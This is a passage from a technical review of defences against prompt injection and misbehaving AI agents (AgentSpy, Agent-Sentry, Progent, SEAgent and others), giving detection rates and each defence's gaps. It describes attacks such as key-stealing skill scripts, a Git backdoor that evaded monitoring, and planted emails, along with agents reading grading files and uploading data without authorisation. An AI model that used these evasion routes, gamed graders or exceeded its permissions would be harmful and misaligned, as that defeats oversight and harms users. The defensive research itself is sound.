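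An attack within a task would be much harder to detect this way. In one run of the bibliography task, the agent made 175 connections to three hosts. One extra connection to an attacker's server would have left the host similarity at 0.99 by the formula, while two ordinary runs of the same task scored only 0.79.

Bühler and colleagues use the comparison to look for odd behaviour in successful runs. For 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on these and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them, such as web searches nobody had asked for. In six, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent had read the files used to grade its work. The tests of the final result had missed all of this. People made these judgements with the similarity scores as a guide, so the figures aren't detection rates.

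### The security rules

AgentSpy's security analysis checks each system call against fixed rules rather than learning what is normal. It raises an alert if a process reads credentials, changes files outside the agent's workspace, runs a program from an untrusted location, gains privileges, or contacts a host that isn't on the task's list.

The analysis is mainly meant to expose malicious skills. In one example, a tampered skill tells the agent to run a script called sync_cache.sh before reporting its results. The script uploads the user's private keys and then does the checking described in the skill. The agent's log shows one successful command, but the system calls show a program opening a key file and connecting to an unlisted host, which breaks two rules.

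Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on one attack from each of five categories: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the malicious instruction. AgentSpy flagged 14 of those 18 runs and none of the other 32.

That is a recall of 78%, but the figure depends heavily on the choice of attacks, because the rules caught four of them every time and never caught the backdoor. The backdoor script changed the settings of Git, the program that manages the project's code, to add an attacker's server as a place to send that code. The agent never sent anything there, so the only change was inside the workspace, where the rules allow any change. A custom rule could flag new servers in the Git settings, but someone would have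 to anticipate this kind of attack to write it.

The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. By the 3/n rule of thumb, 32 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-positive rate of about 9%, and the runs covered only five tasks. Those tasks also seem to have needed no host other than the model provider's. In the earlier experiment, the agent using GPT-5.6 Terra contacted other hosts in 31 of the 77 tasks. An operator would have to list the permitted hosts for each such task, and any omission could cause a false alarm.

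AgentSpy blocks nothing and lets an attack finish inside the microVM so that every step shows up. This makes it more useful for testing a skill before a firm adopts it than for protecting an agent in use. Bühler and colleagues found no statistically significant slowdown from the monitoring, but running times for the same task varied so much that only a large slowdown would have been detectable.

### Joining actions to reasons

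System calls show what an agent ran but not why. Bühler and colleagues mention an agent at OpenAI that uploaded data to a public website without authorisation just to get a web address it could cite. A record of system calls would show the upload but not that the agent wanted a link to cite. When the researchers couldn't tell the purpose of a run, they checked the agent's own log.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with memory poisoning. If the agent writes a file because of a false memory, the system call looks the same as one made for legitimate work.

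The agent's log, by contrast, gives the stated purpose of a command but not all of its effects. The stated purpose may also be wrong or missing. Some model providers return the model's reasoning only in encrypted form.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of record. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an operator run small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of these programs capture the messages between the agent and its model in unencrypted form, as they pass through the encryption library. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections.

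AgentSight uses three clues to link an action to a model's response. The process must descend from the agent, the action should follow the response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a command, file name or web address from the response may reappear in the system call. A second language model then assesses from the combined record whether the actions make sense for the task.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on an agent told to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page whose hidden instructions made it send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server as if this were part of the build. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. AgentSpy's rule about unlisted hosts would probably have caught this attack too, but the combined record also shows how the web page led to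 the upload.

The monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average and 4.9% at worst. Zheng and colleagues report case studies of detection, but no recall or false-positive rate. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and that text could mislead it, as it could the model in TraceAegis.

### Sandboxes

The operating system can also block actions by running a process in a sandbox, which is a set of limits on that process and everything it starts. The limits usually cover which folders a process may read or change, which hosts it may contact, and which programs it may run and with what privileges. For the build, a sandbox might allow changes only in the project folder and connections only to the library's server. The added step that uploads private keys would then fail because the sandbox would block the connection to the attacker's server.

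Current coding agents use limits of this kind. Bühler and colleagues, citing the developers' documentation, report that OpenAI's Codex by default and Anthropic's Claude Code in manual mode allow changes inside the workspace but restrict network access and changes elsewhere. Zou and colleagues note that Anthropic also publishes a separate tool, sandbox-runtime, which restricts file and network access at the operating-system level. The Git backdoor that AgentSpy missed might well get past such limits too, because it changed only a file in the workspace.

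NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform is a reference design that combines a sandboxing runtime called OpenShell with NVIDIA Sentry and security enforcement in BlueField-4 hardware. OpenShell denies access by default and grants permissions for the agent's declared task. According to NVIDIA, each agent runs in its own sandbox with a separate policy file, and the agent cannot reach the policy because OpenShell enforces it outside the agent's process. NVIDIA lists Claude Code and Codex among the agents that OpenShell can run.

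OpenShell is older than the AgentSpy study. Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, reported in March that NVIDIA had announced a software bundle containing it. Ashley lists three components of OpenShell: the sandbox; a policy engine for files, network access and processes; and a router that controls where the agent's model requests go.

These statements describe a design rather than test results. In its guide to running a local agent with such controls, NVIDIA tells users to start with a fresh device or virtual machine that holds no personal data, confidential information or sensitive credentials. This is sensible advice for anyone trying a new sandbox, though it may be ordinary legal caution.

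### Setting the limits for each tool call

A sandbox with one set of limits for a whole session has to allow everything that any step needs. If the agent needs the internet to read documentation, the build can use the internet too. Zou and colleagues propose setting new limits before each tool runs. In their AgentKernel design, a privileged program works out which files, hosts and domain-name lookups the tool may use, based on the agent's permissions and those the tool declares. It installs this allowlist in the kernel through eBPF, and every process the tool starts inherits it. For the build, the allowlist could leave out the documentation site and the folder with the private keys.

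AgentKernel is still a proposal. Zou and colleagues say that measurements of its speed and security under realistic workloads are pending, including how long it takes to install and remove an allowlist for every call. They claim that a tool can't reach anything outside its allowlist, but also that AgentKernel pauses a process after a violation, so it is unclear whether the forbidden action would already have happened.

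Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a related system, *ActPlane*, which also enforces rules in the kernel. (Yusheng Zheng is also the first author of the AgentSight paper.) ActPlane's rules can depend on earlier events. One rule stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. Another can stop any process that has read a file of secrets from connecting to the internet.

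In one experiment, a language model read descriptions of 361 workplace tasks and wrote rules for 303 of them before the agent started. The other 58 had no rules because their descriptions named no specific action that the operating system could observe. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it, so it would probably interrupt a good deal of legitimate work. In separate speed tests, enforcement added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and up to 8.4% to a build of the Linux kernel.

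Another experiment compared ActPlane with controls that monitor only tool calls. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real software projects and had an agent generate 190 sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. A third of the violations happened directly in a tool call, and the rest through a script or a harmless-looking file. Each control had to detect the violation and get the agent to correct it.

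| Control | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sessions wrongly stopped (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that checks each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns matched against tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 18 |

The controls that monitored only tool calls caught almost none of the violations hidden in harmless-looking files. The benchmark was bound to favour ActPlane because its designers made two-thirds of the violations indirect, but it confirms that the gap in the tool-call log matters for enforcement.

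The explanations made a surprisingly large difference. Without them, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of the violations, but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of those cases. An ordinary sandbox usually returns a bare error such as "permission denied", which may be enough to stop a theft but may not show an agent that has made an honest mistake how to correct it.

### Permitted services

The 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane failed to stop included harmful chat messages and harmful text in files. In other tasks among the 28, the agent acted through a service, for example by uploading a file to a server or changing a database. Zheng and colleagues explain that the kernel rules didn't cover what happened inside the service, and that ActPlane would need extensions for the protocols involved.

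A sandbox may also have flaws, as some of the agent breaches of 2026 showed, but even a perfect one can't distinguish wanted from unwanted uses of a permitted service. The office worker's agent could still mail an invoice to a thief, and a coding agent with access to a code-hosting site can upload the firm's code to an attacker's account there. Shortening the list of permitted hosts wouldn't help in either case, because the legitimate action and the theft use the same host.

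## Agent-Sentry: blocking tool calls outside learned behaviour

Agent-Sentry, which Sequeira and colleagues posted in March 2026 and revised in May, checks each action an agent tries to take before the tool runs. It learns from earlier sessions how the agent normally acts and where the values in its calls come from. A sandbox that lets an office worker's agent send mail will let it send an invoice to accounts or to a thief, but Agent-Sentry also checks whether the worker typed the recipient's address or the agent read it in a stranger's message. It uses this information to help decide whether to allow the email.

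Agent-Sentry is therefore an anomaly detector that also enforces, unlike TraceAegis, which examines a trace only after the agent has finished. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists it among systems that record actions for later judgement instead of stopping them, but this seems to be a mistake. (An unrelated defence, *AgentSentry* (2026), has almost the same name.)

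### The provenance graph

Agent-Sentry divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which only read, and action tools, which change something, and it checks only the actions. In the office worker's case, searching and reading are retrievals, and sending and deleting are actions.

For each action, the provenance graph records which tools the agent called beforehand and where each argument came from, such as the user's request or an earlier tool's output. The May version also records whether the agent copied the value word for word, derived it from the source or generated it. When the agent forwards an invoice, for example, it might copy the recipient from the worker's request, derive the subject line from the invoice and generate the covering note.

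The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from an untrusted source, and that a check on the tool alone would miss this.

However, the source of a value alone doesn't determine whether an action is allowed. In an example from *APEX* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to read the number from a tool, but the payment is still authorised.

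### One email through three layers

Suppose the worker asks the agent to forward the printing firm's invoice to the new bookkeeper, whose address is in a colleague's message. On another day, the worker asks only for a summary of the inbox, but a planted message tells the agent to forward the invoice to an outside address. In both cases the agent searches the inbox, reads some messages and sends an email to an address it copied from one of them.

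The first layer is a structural classifier, which can allow the action, block it or pass it on. Sequeira and colleagues built two versions. One is an XGBoost classifier with 17 numerical features. XGBoost was also the kind of classifier that did best in Zavrak's test on RAS-Eval. The other version combines 11 hand-written detectors. Eight of them look for anomalies, such as an argument from a tool that has never supplied it before, or the absence of a retrieval that came before this action in at least 80% of benign runs. The other three look for signs that the action is legitimate, such as every sensitive value appearing word for word in the user's request.

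Each detector is too unreliable to use alone, so the rule-based version looks for combinations of two or more. A combination of warnings seen in past attacks but never in a benign action counts as evidence of an attack, and a combination of reassuring signs seen only in benign actions counts as evidence that the action is benign. If the worker had typed the bookkeeper's address, this layer might well have allowed the email immediately. But the two emails have the same structure, so suppose it passes both on.

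This layer learns from labelled attacks as well as legitimate sessions, although the paper's abstract mentions only the legitimate ones. An operator would therefore need examples of attacks, as with Zavrak's classifiers.

The second layer compares sensitive values, such as addresses and account numbers, with an allowlist drawn from trusted sources. The list would probably include the accounts department's address, but it doesn't include the new bookkeeper's or the attacker's, so this layer can't approve an email to either of them.

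The third layer is a language model judge. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the source of each argument, some of the preceding calls and excerpts from the untrusted material. It is prompted to determine whether any passage contains instructions to the AI, whether the argument's value came from such a passage, and whether the action serves the user's goal. The colleague's message only states the bookkeeper's address, and the worker told the agent to use it, so the judge should allow that email. It should block the other email, because the planted message contains an order that the worker never asked the agent to follow.

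### Results on familiar and new sessions

Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), which has agents for GitHub, shopping and daily life. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions in the material that agents read, so a defence can't treat every instruction there as an attack. *AgentDyn* reports that nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks performed poorly on it.

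To build their test set, Sequeira and colleagues ran the benchmarks' user tasks with the planted attacks. They kept sessions in which the agent completed the user's task or achieved the attacker's goal, then replayed them through Agent-Sentry. It blocked 94.3% of the successful injections and allowed 95.4% of benign runs, according to the introduction and detailed results. The abstract gives 95.1% for benign runs, which is probably a slip.

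The more important problem is that Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on the same benign sessions it had learned from. They did this to compare it fairly with two other defences, Progent and CaMeL, whose policies people write with full knowledge of the benchmark. The choice is reasonable for that comparison, but the results don't show how Agent-Sentry handles a new task. To test that, they also trained it on four-fifths of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

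| First layer | Tested on | Attacks blocked | Benign runs allowed | Benign shopping runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Sessions it had learned from | 94.3% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Rules | New sessions | 93.2% | 87.1% | 72.7% |
| XGBoost | New sessions | 91.2% | 69.1% | 36.4% |

Agent-Sentry blocked almost as many attacks in new sessions, but it also blocked many more benign runs. Users in this test set tend to delegate a lot to the agent, which Sequeira and colleagues consider less realistic than the wider range of requests in their larger benchmark. With XGBoost, more training data of the same kind did not help Agent-Sentry allow more benign runs. It allowed 70.6% after learning from half of the sessions and 69.1% after learning from four-fifths.

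The test set is also small. All of the shopping agent's percentages are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it had only 11 benign runs. The seven agents together seem to have had fewer than 100. If Agent-Sentry wrongly blocked four of about 90 benign runs, its true rate of wrongful blocking could be from about 1% to 11%.

The larger benchmark, Agent-Sentry Bench, had 1,455 benign sessions and 5,278 attacks in the March version. After learning from all of them, Agent-Sentry allowed 94.6% of the benign sessions and blocked 90.5% of the attacks. It did worst on the Slack agent, where 18.6% of attacks got through.

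Those attacks were partly artificial. A program added the attacker's instruction to the first tool result in a benign session, then attached the actions of an agent whose user had asked for the harmful task directly. The harmful actions therefore came from an agent following its user's request, not an injected instruction. The May version uses real runs in which the injection succeeded.

### How often the judge decides

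The judge received 3.0% of decisions when XGBoost was the first layer, compared with 31.0% when the rules were. The first two layers decided the rest in less than a hundredth of a second per session.

Sequeira and colleagues estimate an average delay per session of 0.07 seconds with XGBoost and 0.74 seconds with the rules, compared with 2.40 seconds if the judge reviewed every action. They assume two actions per session and 1.2 seconds per judgement. With XGBoost, most users would notice no delay, but someone whose action went to the judge would wait over a second. In the March version's test on AgentDojo, the average time per task rose from 4.03 to 7.89 seconds.

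The rule-based version of Agent-Sentry has the best accuracy, but it sends almost a third of decisions to the judge. The XGBoost version is much faster, but it blocked almost a third of benign runs in new sessions.

On the revised Agent-Sentry Bench, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of benign sessions and blocked 95.4% of attacks, so the other layers may contribute more to speed than to accuracy. But its performance depends heavily on the prompt. With a simpler prompt and the same model, it blocked 61.2% of attacks on the banking agent, down from 98.7%, and allowed 52.4% of benign GitHub sessions, down from 92.0%. Sequeira and colleagues argue that this sensitivity is a good reason to send the judge as few cases as possible.

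### When a legitimate task is new

In the March experiments, the share of benign sessions that Agent-Sentry allowed fell from 94.6% to 79.6% when it learned from half of the sessions instead of all of them. The test included the half it had learned from. If it still allowed 94.6% of those, it allowed only about 65% of the unfamiliar ones.

Learning from more sessions reduced wrong blocks but raised the attack success rate from 7.5% with half of the sessions to 9.5% with all of them. Some patterns that had seemed to occur only in attacks turned out to occur in legitimate work too. Agent-Sentry could no longer block them outright, so it sent them to the judge, which sometimes allowed the attack.

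In the example of the new bookkeeper, Agent-Sentry may treat forwarding an invoice to an address from a message as a sign of attack until somebody does it legitimately. Once that pattern is in the record of normal behaviour, a theft with the same structure becomes harder to block. In the March tests, even with full coverage, Agent-Sentry couldn't classify 62% of the banking sessions and 70% of the Slack sessions from structure alone.

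Sequeira and colleagues send unfamiliar actions to the judge and propose adding new patterns to the record periodically, after an automated check or a developer's review. They didn't build the updating process. If a reviewer mistook an attack for a legitimate task, the update would make similar attacks easier, much as a bad training trace would in TraceAegis.

### Provenance reported by the agent

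In the March version, a program worked out where each argument came from by matching its text against the user's request and earlier tool outputs. The May version relies on the agent to report each argument's source and how it used that source. An agent that has followed a planted instruction might report that the attacker's address came from the worker.

Sequeira and colleagues check the agent's report against the text. The detector for values from the user's request approves only if every sensitive value appears word for word in that request. Another detector raises a warning if the agent names an untrusted source that doesn't contain the value. The judge is also instructed to inspect messages that the agent read but didn't cite, because agents sometimes follow an instruction from one of them and name the user as the source.

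These checks suit addresses and account numbers, which an agent normally copies exactly, but are weaker for values the agent changes. For example, one detector can accept a derived file or repository path if a single word in the path appears in trusted text.

The May version also gives the judge excerpts from untrusted messages. In March, the judge received only trusted inputs, and Sequeira and colleagues argued that it therefore added no new way to attack the system. They also criticised another defence, AgentArmor, for using language models to read retrieved content. The new prompt marks the excerpts as data and tells the judge never to follow instructions in them. But the judge is a language model and may not follow that rule, so an attacker could try to write a message that fools both the agent and the judge. The change probably still helps against ordinary attacks, because the excerpts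 show whether an address came from a plain statement or a command.

Even a correct record of sources can miss an attacker's influence on the agent's decision. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that untrusted text can affect whether an agent takes an action without supplying any of the action's data. Suppose the worker types a supplier's address and asks the agent to send a contract there once the manager has approved it. If an attacker plants a false notice of approval, the agent may send the contract too early, even though the address came from the worker.

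The user's request may not be trustworthy either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that systems of this kind usually trust whatever the user enters, which fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text.

### Harms outside its scope

Sequeira and colleagues exclude harm done only through text from Agent-Sentry's scope. If a planted message puts false bank details in the agent's summary and a worker then pays the thief by hand, the agent takes no action that Agent-Sentry could block. They also exclude jailbreaks. Agent-Sentry treats the user's request as trusted, so it would be unlikely to block a harmful action that the user asked for. For such problems, they recommend combining Agent-Sentry with defences that filter the input or make the model more robust.

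Ambiguous requests are the most serious exclusion, because people often leave details to an agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 user tasks as fully specified. Another 30 leave some of the arguments open, and 12 leave the choice of action open. If the worker tells the agent to do whatever the printing firm has asked, the worker may want it to follow an instruction in an email. The judge would have trouble distinguishing the firm's real requests from forged ones.

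In the March version, Sequeira and colleagues accept that an attack can succeed if it follows a normal pattern and fits the apparent purpose of the request. They suggest adding information about the user's identity and permissions, along with rules such as spending limits. This would make Agent-Sentry depend less on past behaviour and more on manually written policies.

### What one wrong block in twenty means

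Suppose a worker gives the agent ten tasks a day. If Agent-Sentry wrongly blocked 4.9% of them, as the abstract's figure implies, it would interrupt legitimate work about once every two days. At the 12.9% rate for new sessions with the rules, it would do so more than once a day.

Most blocks would also be mistakes if attacks were rare. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, the 94.3% and 95.1% figures would give about 52 wrong blocks for every attack stopped. When Sequeira and colleagues tested a mostly benign mix of sessions, the success rates hardly changed, but the number of wrong blocks rose.

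How much a wrong block matters depends on what happens next. Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded sessions, so their results don't show whether a blocked agent could have finished the task another way. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier can block actions. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the agent then looks for a safer approach, and the system asks a person after three consecutive blocks or twenty in total.

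Asking a person for approval is a weak safeguard if that person has stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people tired of approving actions may stop paying close attention or turn off the prompts. An office worker who had seen dozens of harmless emails blocked might well approve an email to the thief.

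Results from auto mode give some idea of what users will tolerate. Backslash Security cites Anthropic's figures of a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 17% miss rate for actions that go beyond what the user wanted. The false-positive rate can't be compared directly with Agent-Sentry's, which is per run. If the 0.4% applies to single actions and errors are independent, a session with 13 actions would have about a 5% chance of a wrong block. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's team found at least one block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts and still considered the system a good balance between speed and control. The team didn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

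## Progent: written privilege rules for tool calls

Agent-Sentry infers from past sessions what an agent may do. A company could instead write this down as rules, such as one that lets the agent pay only the printing firm, and at most 500 euros at a time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules of this kind before the tool runs. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. But a language model usually writes the rules, and that step causes most of the difficulty.

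### The policy language

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, sets conditions on their arguments, and names a fallback for refused calls. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, or match text against a pattern, and a rule can combine them with "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose the office worker's agent also has a payment tool that takes an account and an amount. The policy below is an invented example in Progent's notation.

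```
forbid send_payment when { 500 < amount }, fallback request user inspection
allow send_payment when { account == "PRINT-4471" }, fallback return message
```

For each tool call, Progent checks that tool's rules, starting with the forbid rules. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

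| Call | Forbid rule | Allow rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 euros to PRINT-4471 | Doesn't apply | Applies | The payment goes through |
| 240 euros to EVE-9920 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Progent blocks the call and returns an error |
| 900 euros to PRINT-4471 | Applies | Not reached | The worker decides |

The error in the second case includes the reason, a restatement of the user's task and an instruction to try other tools or arguments, so the agent can finish the legitimate part of its work. A fallback can also end the session.

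The firm would probably write the first rule once, for every task, while the second applies only to this task. Progent calls fixed rules like the first "generic policies" and applies them before the rules for the current task, which can't override them.

Conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call, so the agent could pay the printing firm 450 euros twice unless the rules changed after the first payment. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as an inflated invoice for 480 euros from the printing firm itself. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside their scope, along with attacks that change only the text of an agent's answer.

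### How the rules change during a task

If the worker says only "pay the printing firm's invoice", nobody can write the second rule yet, because the account number is in the invoice. Progent therefore has a language model write a first policy from the request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. As the agent works, a model can propose changes to the policy. It first decides whether a tool call might require an update, without seeing the tool's response. It reads the response and drafts a new policy only if the answer is yes.

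Progent then compares the drafts. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. Nobody could list every possible payment, so Progent turns both policies into logical formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If the draft lowers the limit from 500 to 250 euros, no such call exists. If it adds the account EVE-9920, a payment to that account is one.

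Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions, but changes that expand them must be approved by a person or by a setting that accepts or refuses them. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

This guarantee limits what the agent may do, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining permissions are the right ones. Suppose the first policy allowed payments to any account because it was written before the model had the account details. The agent then reads a forged invoice, and the model replaces "any account" with the thief's. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change without asking anyone. The first policy already allowed a payment to the thief, but now it is the only payment the agent can make. A first policy with no payment rule would be safer because somebody would have to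 approve the account, though that person would still need to know the printing firm's real account number.

### Results with model-written and human-written rules

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB (Agent Security Bench), which has ten agent scenarios and five templates for planted instructions. GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the rules. In the main tests, the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user.

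| Who wrote the rules | AgentDojo attack success | ASB attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 39.9% | 70.3% |
| A model, once, with no later changes | 2.5% | – |
| A model, with every expansion approved | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| A model, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% | – |
| People | – | 0% |

The AgentDojo runs also used hand-written generic rules that allow harmless read-only tools, so only the 3.9% on ASB comes entirely from model-written rules.

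The 1.0% can't be due to the solver, because the approver accepted every expansion it flagged. The improvement must have come from the model writing sensible rules and from a check that enforced them. This is encouraging, but it means the main results don't test monotonic confinement. As expected, a setting that refused every expansion let through fewer attacks than the one that approved them all.

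Both zeros depend on a well-informed person. On ASB, the attacks that got past the model's rules mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think even people would struggle to tell them apart without knowing beforehand which calls to trust. On AgentDojo, they assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. A worker who approves almost every prompt, as Claude Code's users do, would be a weaker safeguard. There would be few prompts, though, since only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

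Shi and colleagues show task success only in charts. They say that Progent maintained it on both benchmarks, and that when other models ran the agent, task success without an attack fell only marginally, if at all. Under attack, those agents completed more of their tasks with Progent than without it. Progent also made agents using models newer than GPT-4o somewhat more secure. With Claude Sonnet 4, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

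The researchers also planted instructions for the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. Attack success rose only marginally, even though the approver accepted every expansion. They left out two of AgentDojo's travel attacks, which steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop them.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in a proxy

Putting the rules in the agent's prompt would be easier. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested this approach with 200 requests for which the agent wasn't allowed to use the most relevant tool. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

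Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools, some permitted and some forbidden. It either received no guidance, received a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest, or worked behind a proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the list. The table gives the share of requests for which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
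| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In the experiment, the 48.5–68.5% rate came from models that had no instructions about which tools they could use, so the 4.0–37.0% is the right measure of how often prompt rules failed. Lee and Lee cite the higher range as the rate under prompt-only control, and Uppala's abstract gives the same impression.

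Even that range may be too high for real agents, because the test forced the models to call a tool. Uppala also tried 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil and let the models decline. With the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. All three models are small, and stronger ones might follow the allowlist more reliably.

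The 0% follows from how the proxy works, so these doubts don't apply to it. The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token, looks up which kinds of tool that role may use, and returns only those. It checks again when the agent makes a call, in case the model names a tool it was never shown. The supposed finance chief's message can change what the model tries to do, but it can't change the token or the policy file. A rule in the prompt isn't separated from the message in this way, because the model processes both together when choosing an action.

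Uppala's proxy classifies whole tools by subject, such as payments or analytics, so a payments agent could still refund $5,000 to anyone. Progent can prevent this by setting conditions on a tool call's arguments, but only if somebody knows which refunds to allow.

### Who knows enough to write the rules

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no developer to set its access rules, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. The user may also not know which tools the task needs. There may not even be one correct set of tools, because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, an agent can choose among plans that need different resources.

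Leaving the choice to the agent doesn't work well. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary over 30% of the time. A model that writes rules may well have the same tendency. People make mistakes too, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on hand-written policies being correct and complete.

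Three other systems each get their rules from a different source: permissions the user grants, labels a developer or administrator assigns, and limits taken from the user's request.

### Permissions that the user grants

AC4A, by Sharma and Grossman (2026), attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. A permission might cover reading the calendar for June 2026, whichever tool the agent uses. With Progent, each tool that reads the calendar would need its own condition on dates.

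When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the calendar application works out which resources the call needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing is left. If the agent asks for June and July but has permission only for June, July is left over and AC4A refuses the call. The same permissions apply to an agent that uses a web browser. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts the agent has no permission for.

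Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June calendar events couldn't read July events or add an event in June. It couldn't book a flight until the user approved that particular flight, and it then needed separate permission to read the credit card. They triggered the forbidden requests themselves and didn't measure attack success or task success rates, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would stop an attack or annoy a user.

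The user's decisions become simpler, because most people understand "June calendar" more easily than a list of tool arguments. But somebody has to write the function that translates calls into resources, and a mistake there goes unnoticed. If a call reads events until mid-February but the function lists only January, an agent with permission for January can read the February events too. On web pages, any element that nobody has mapped stays visible.

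AC4A also can't yet express the 500-euro limit in the payment policy, except by treating payments below the limit as a separate kind of resource. Its permissions last until the user removes them, so permission to change one meeting could later let the agent delete another on the same day.

Users who tire of granting permissions can have a language model infer them. In the most permissive mode, the model also grants them. Sharma and Grossman describe this mode as "not secure at all", except that it keeps a log.

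### Labels and fixed rules

In mandatory access control, central rules apply to everyone, and a program can't pass on its permissions at will. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents with a system called SEAgent. A developer or service provider labels each tool according to what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is private. Agents and document stores get labels too.

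While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of where information has travelled. Its rules forbid certain routes through the graph. One rule blocks any route from a tool that returns unchecked outside material to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Another stops sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool. The labels and forbidden routes stay the same across tasks, so nobody has to write rules for each one.

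On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.1% to 0%. It also fell to 0% on an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark for planted instructions, where up to 80% of attacks had succeeded against an unprotected agent.

The rules behind these zeros may also block much ordinary work. The office worker's agent reads mail from outsiders and then forwards an invoice, which the first rule probably forbids. Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure protection and other benchmarks to measure usefulness, so their results don't show how many of AgentDojo's tasks the agent could still complete. On API-Bank, a set of tool-use tasks, SEAgent wrongly stopped none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed three or more. When Ji and colleagues tested cooperating agents, they turned the rules off and mainly measured the overhead of the monitoring.

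The 5.1% comes from two tasks in which the agent read Wikipedia before recording health data or making an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also let text planted in an article influence a sensitive action.

Changing a label can thus loosen the rules without changing their text. Lee and Lee found the same problem in their trade-data system. Six of the 90 edits they tested changed only how the system classified a field. All six changed what the system permitted, but an automatic comparison of policy texts missed them all. Lee and Lee conclude that an agent may draft rules and classifications, but a person must put them into force.

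SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Progent blocks it. Allowing these actions spares users many interruptions, but an attack by a route nobody anticipated would succeed.

### Permissions taken from the request

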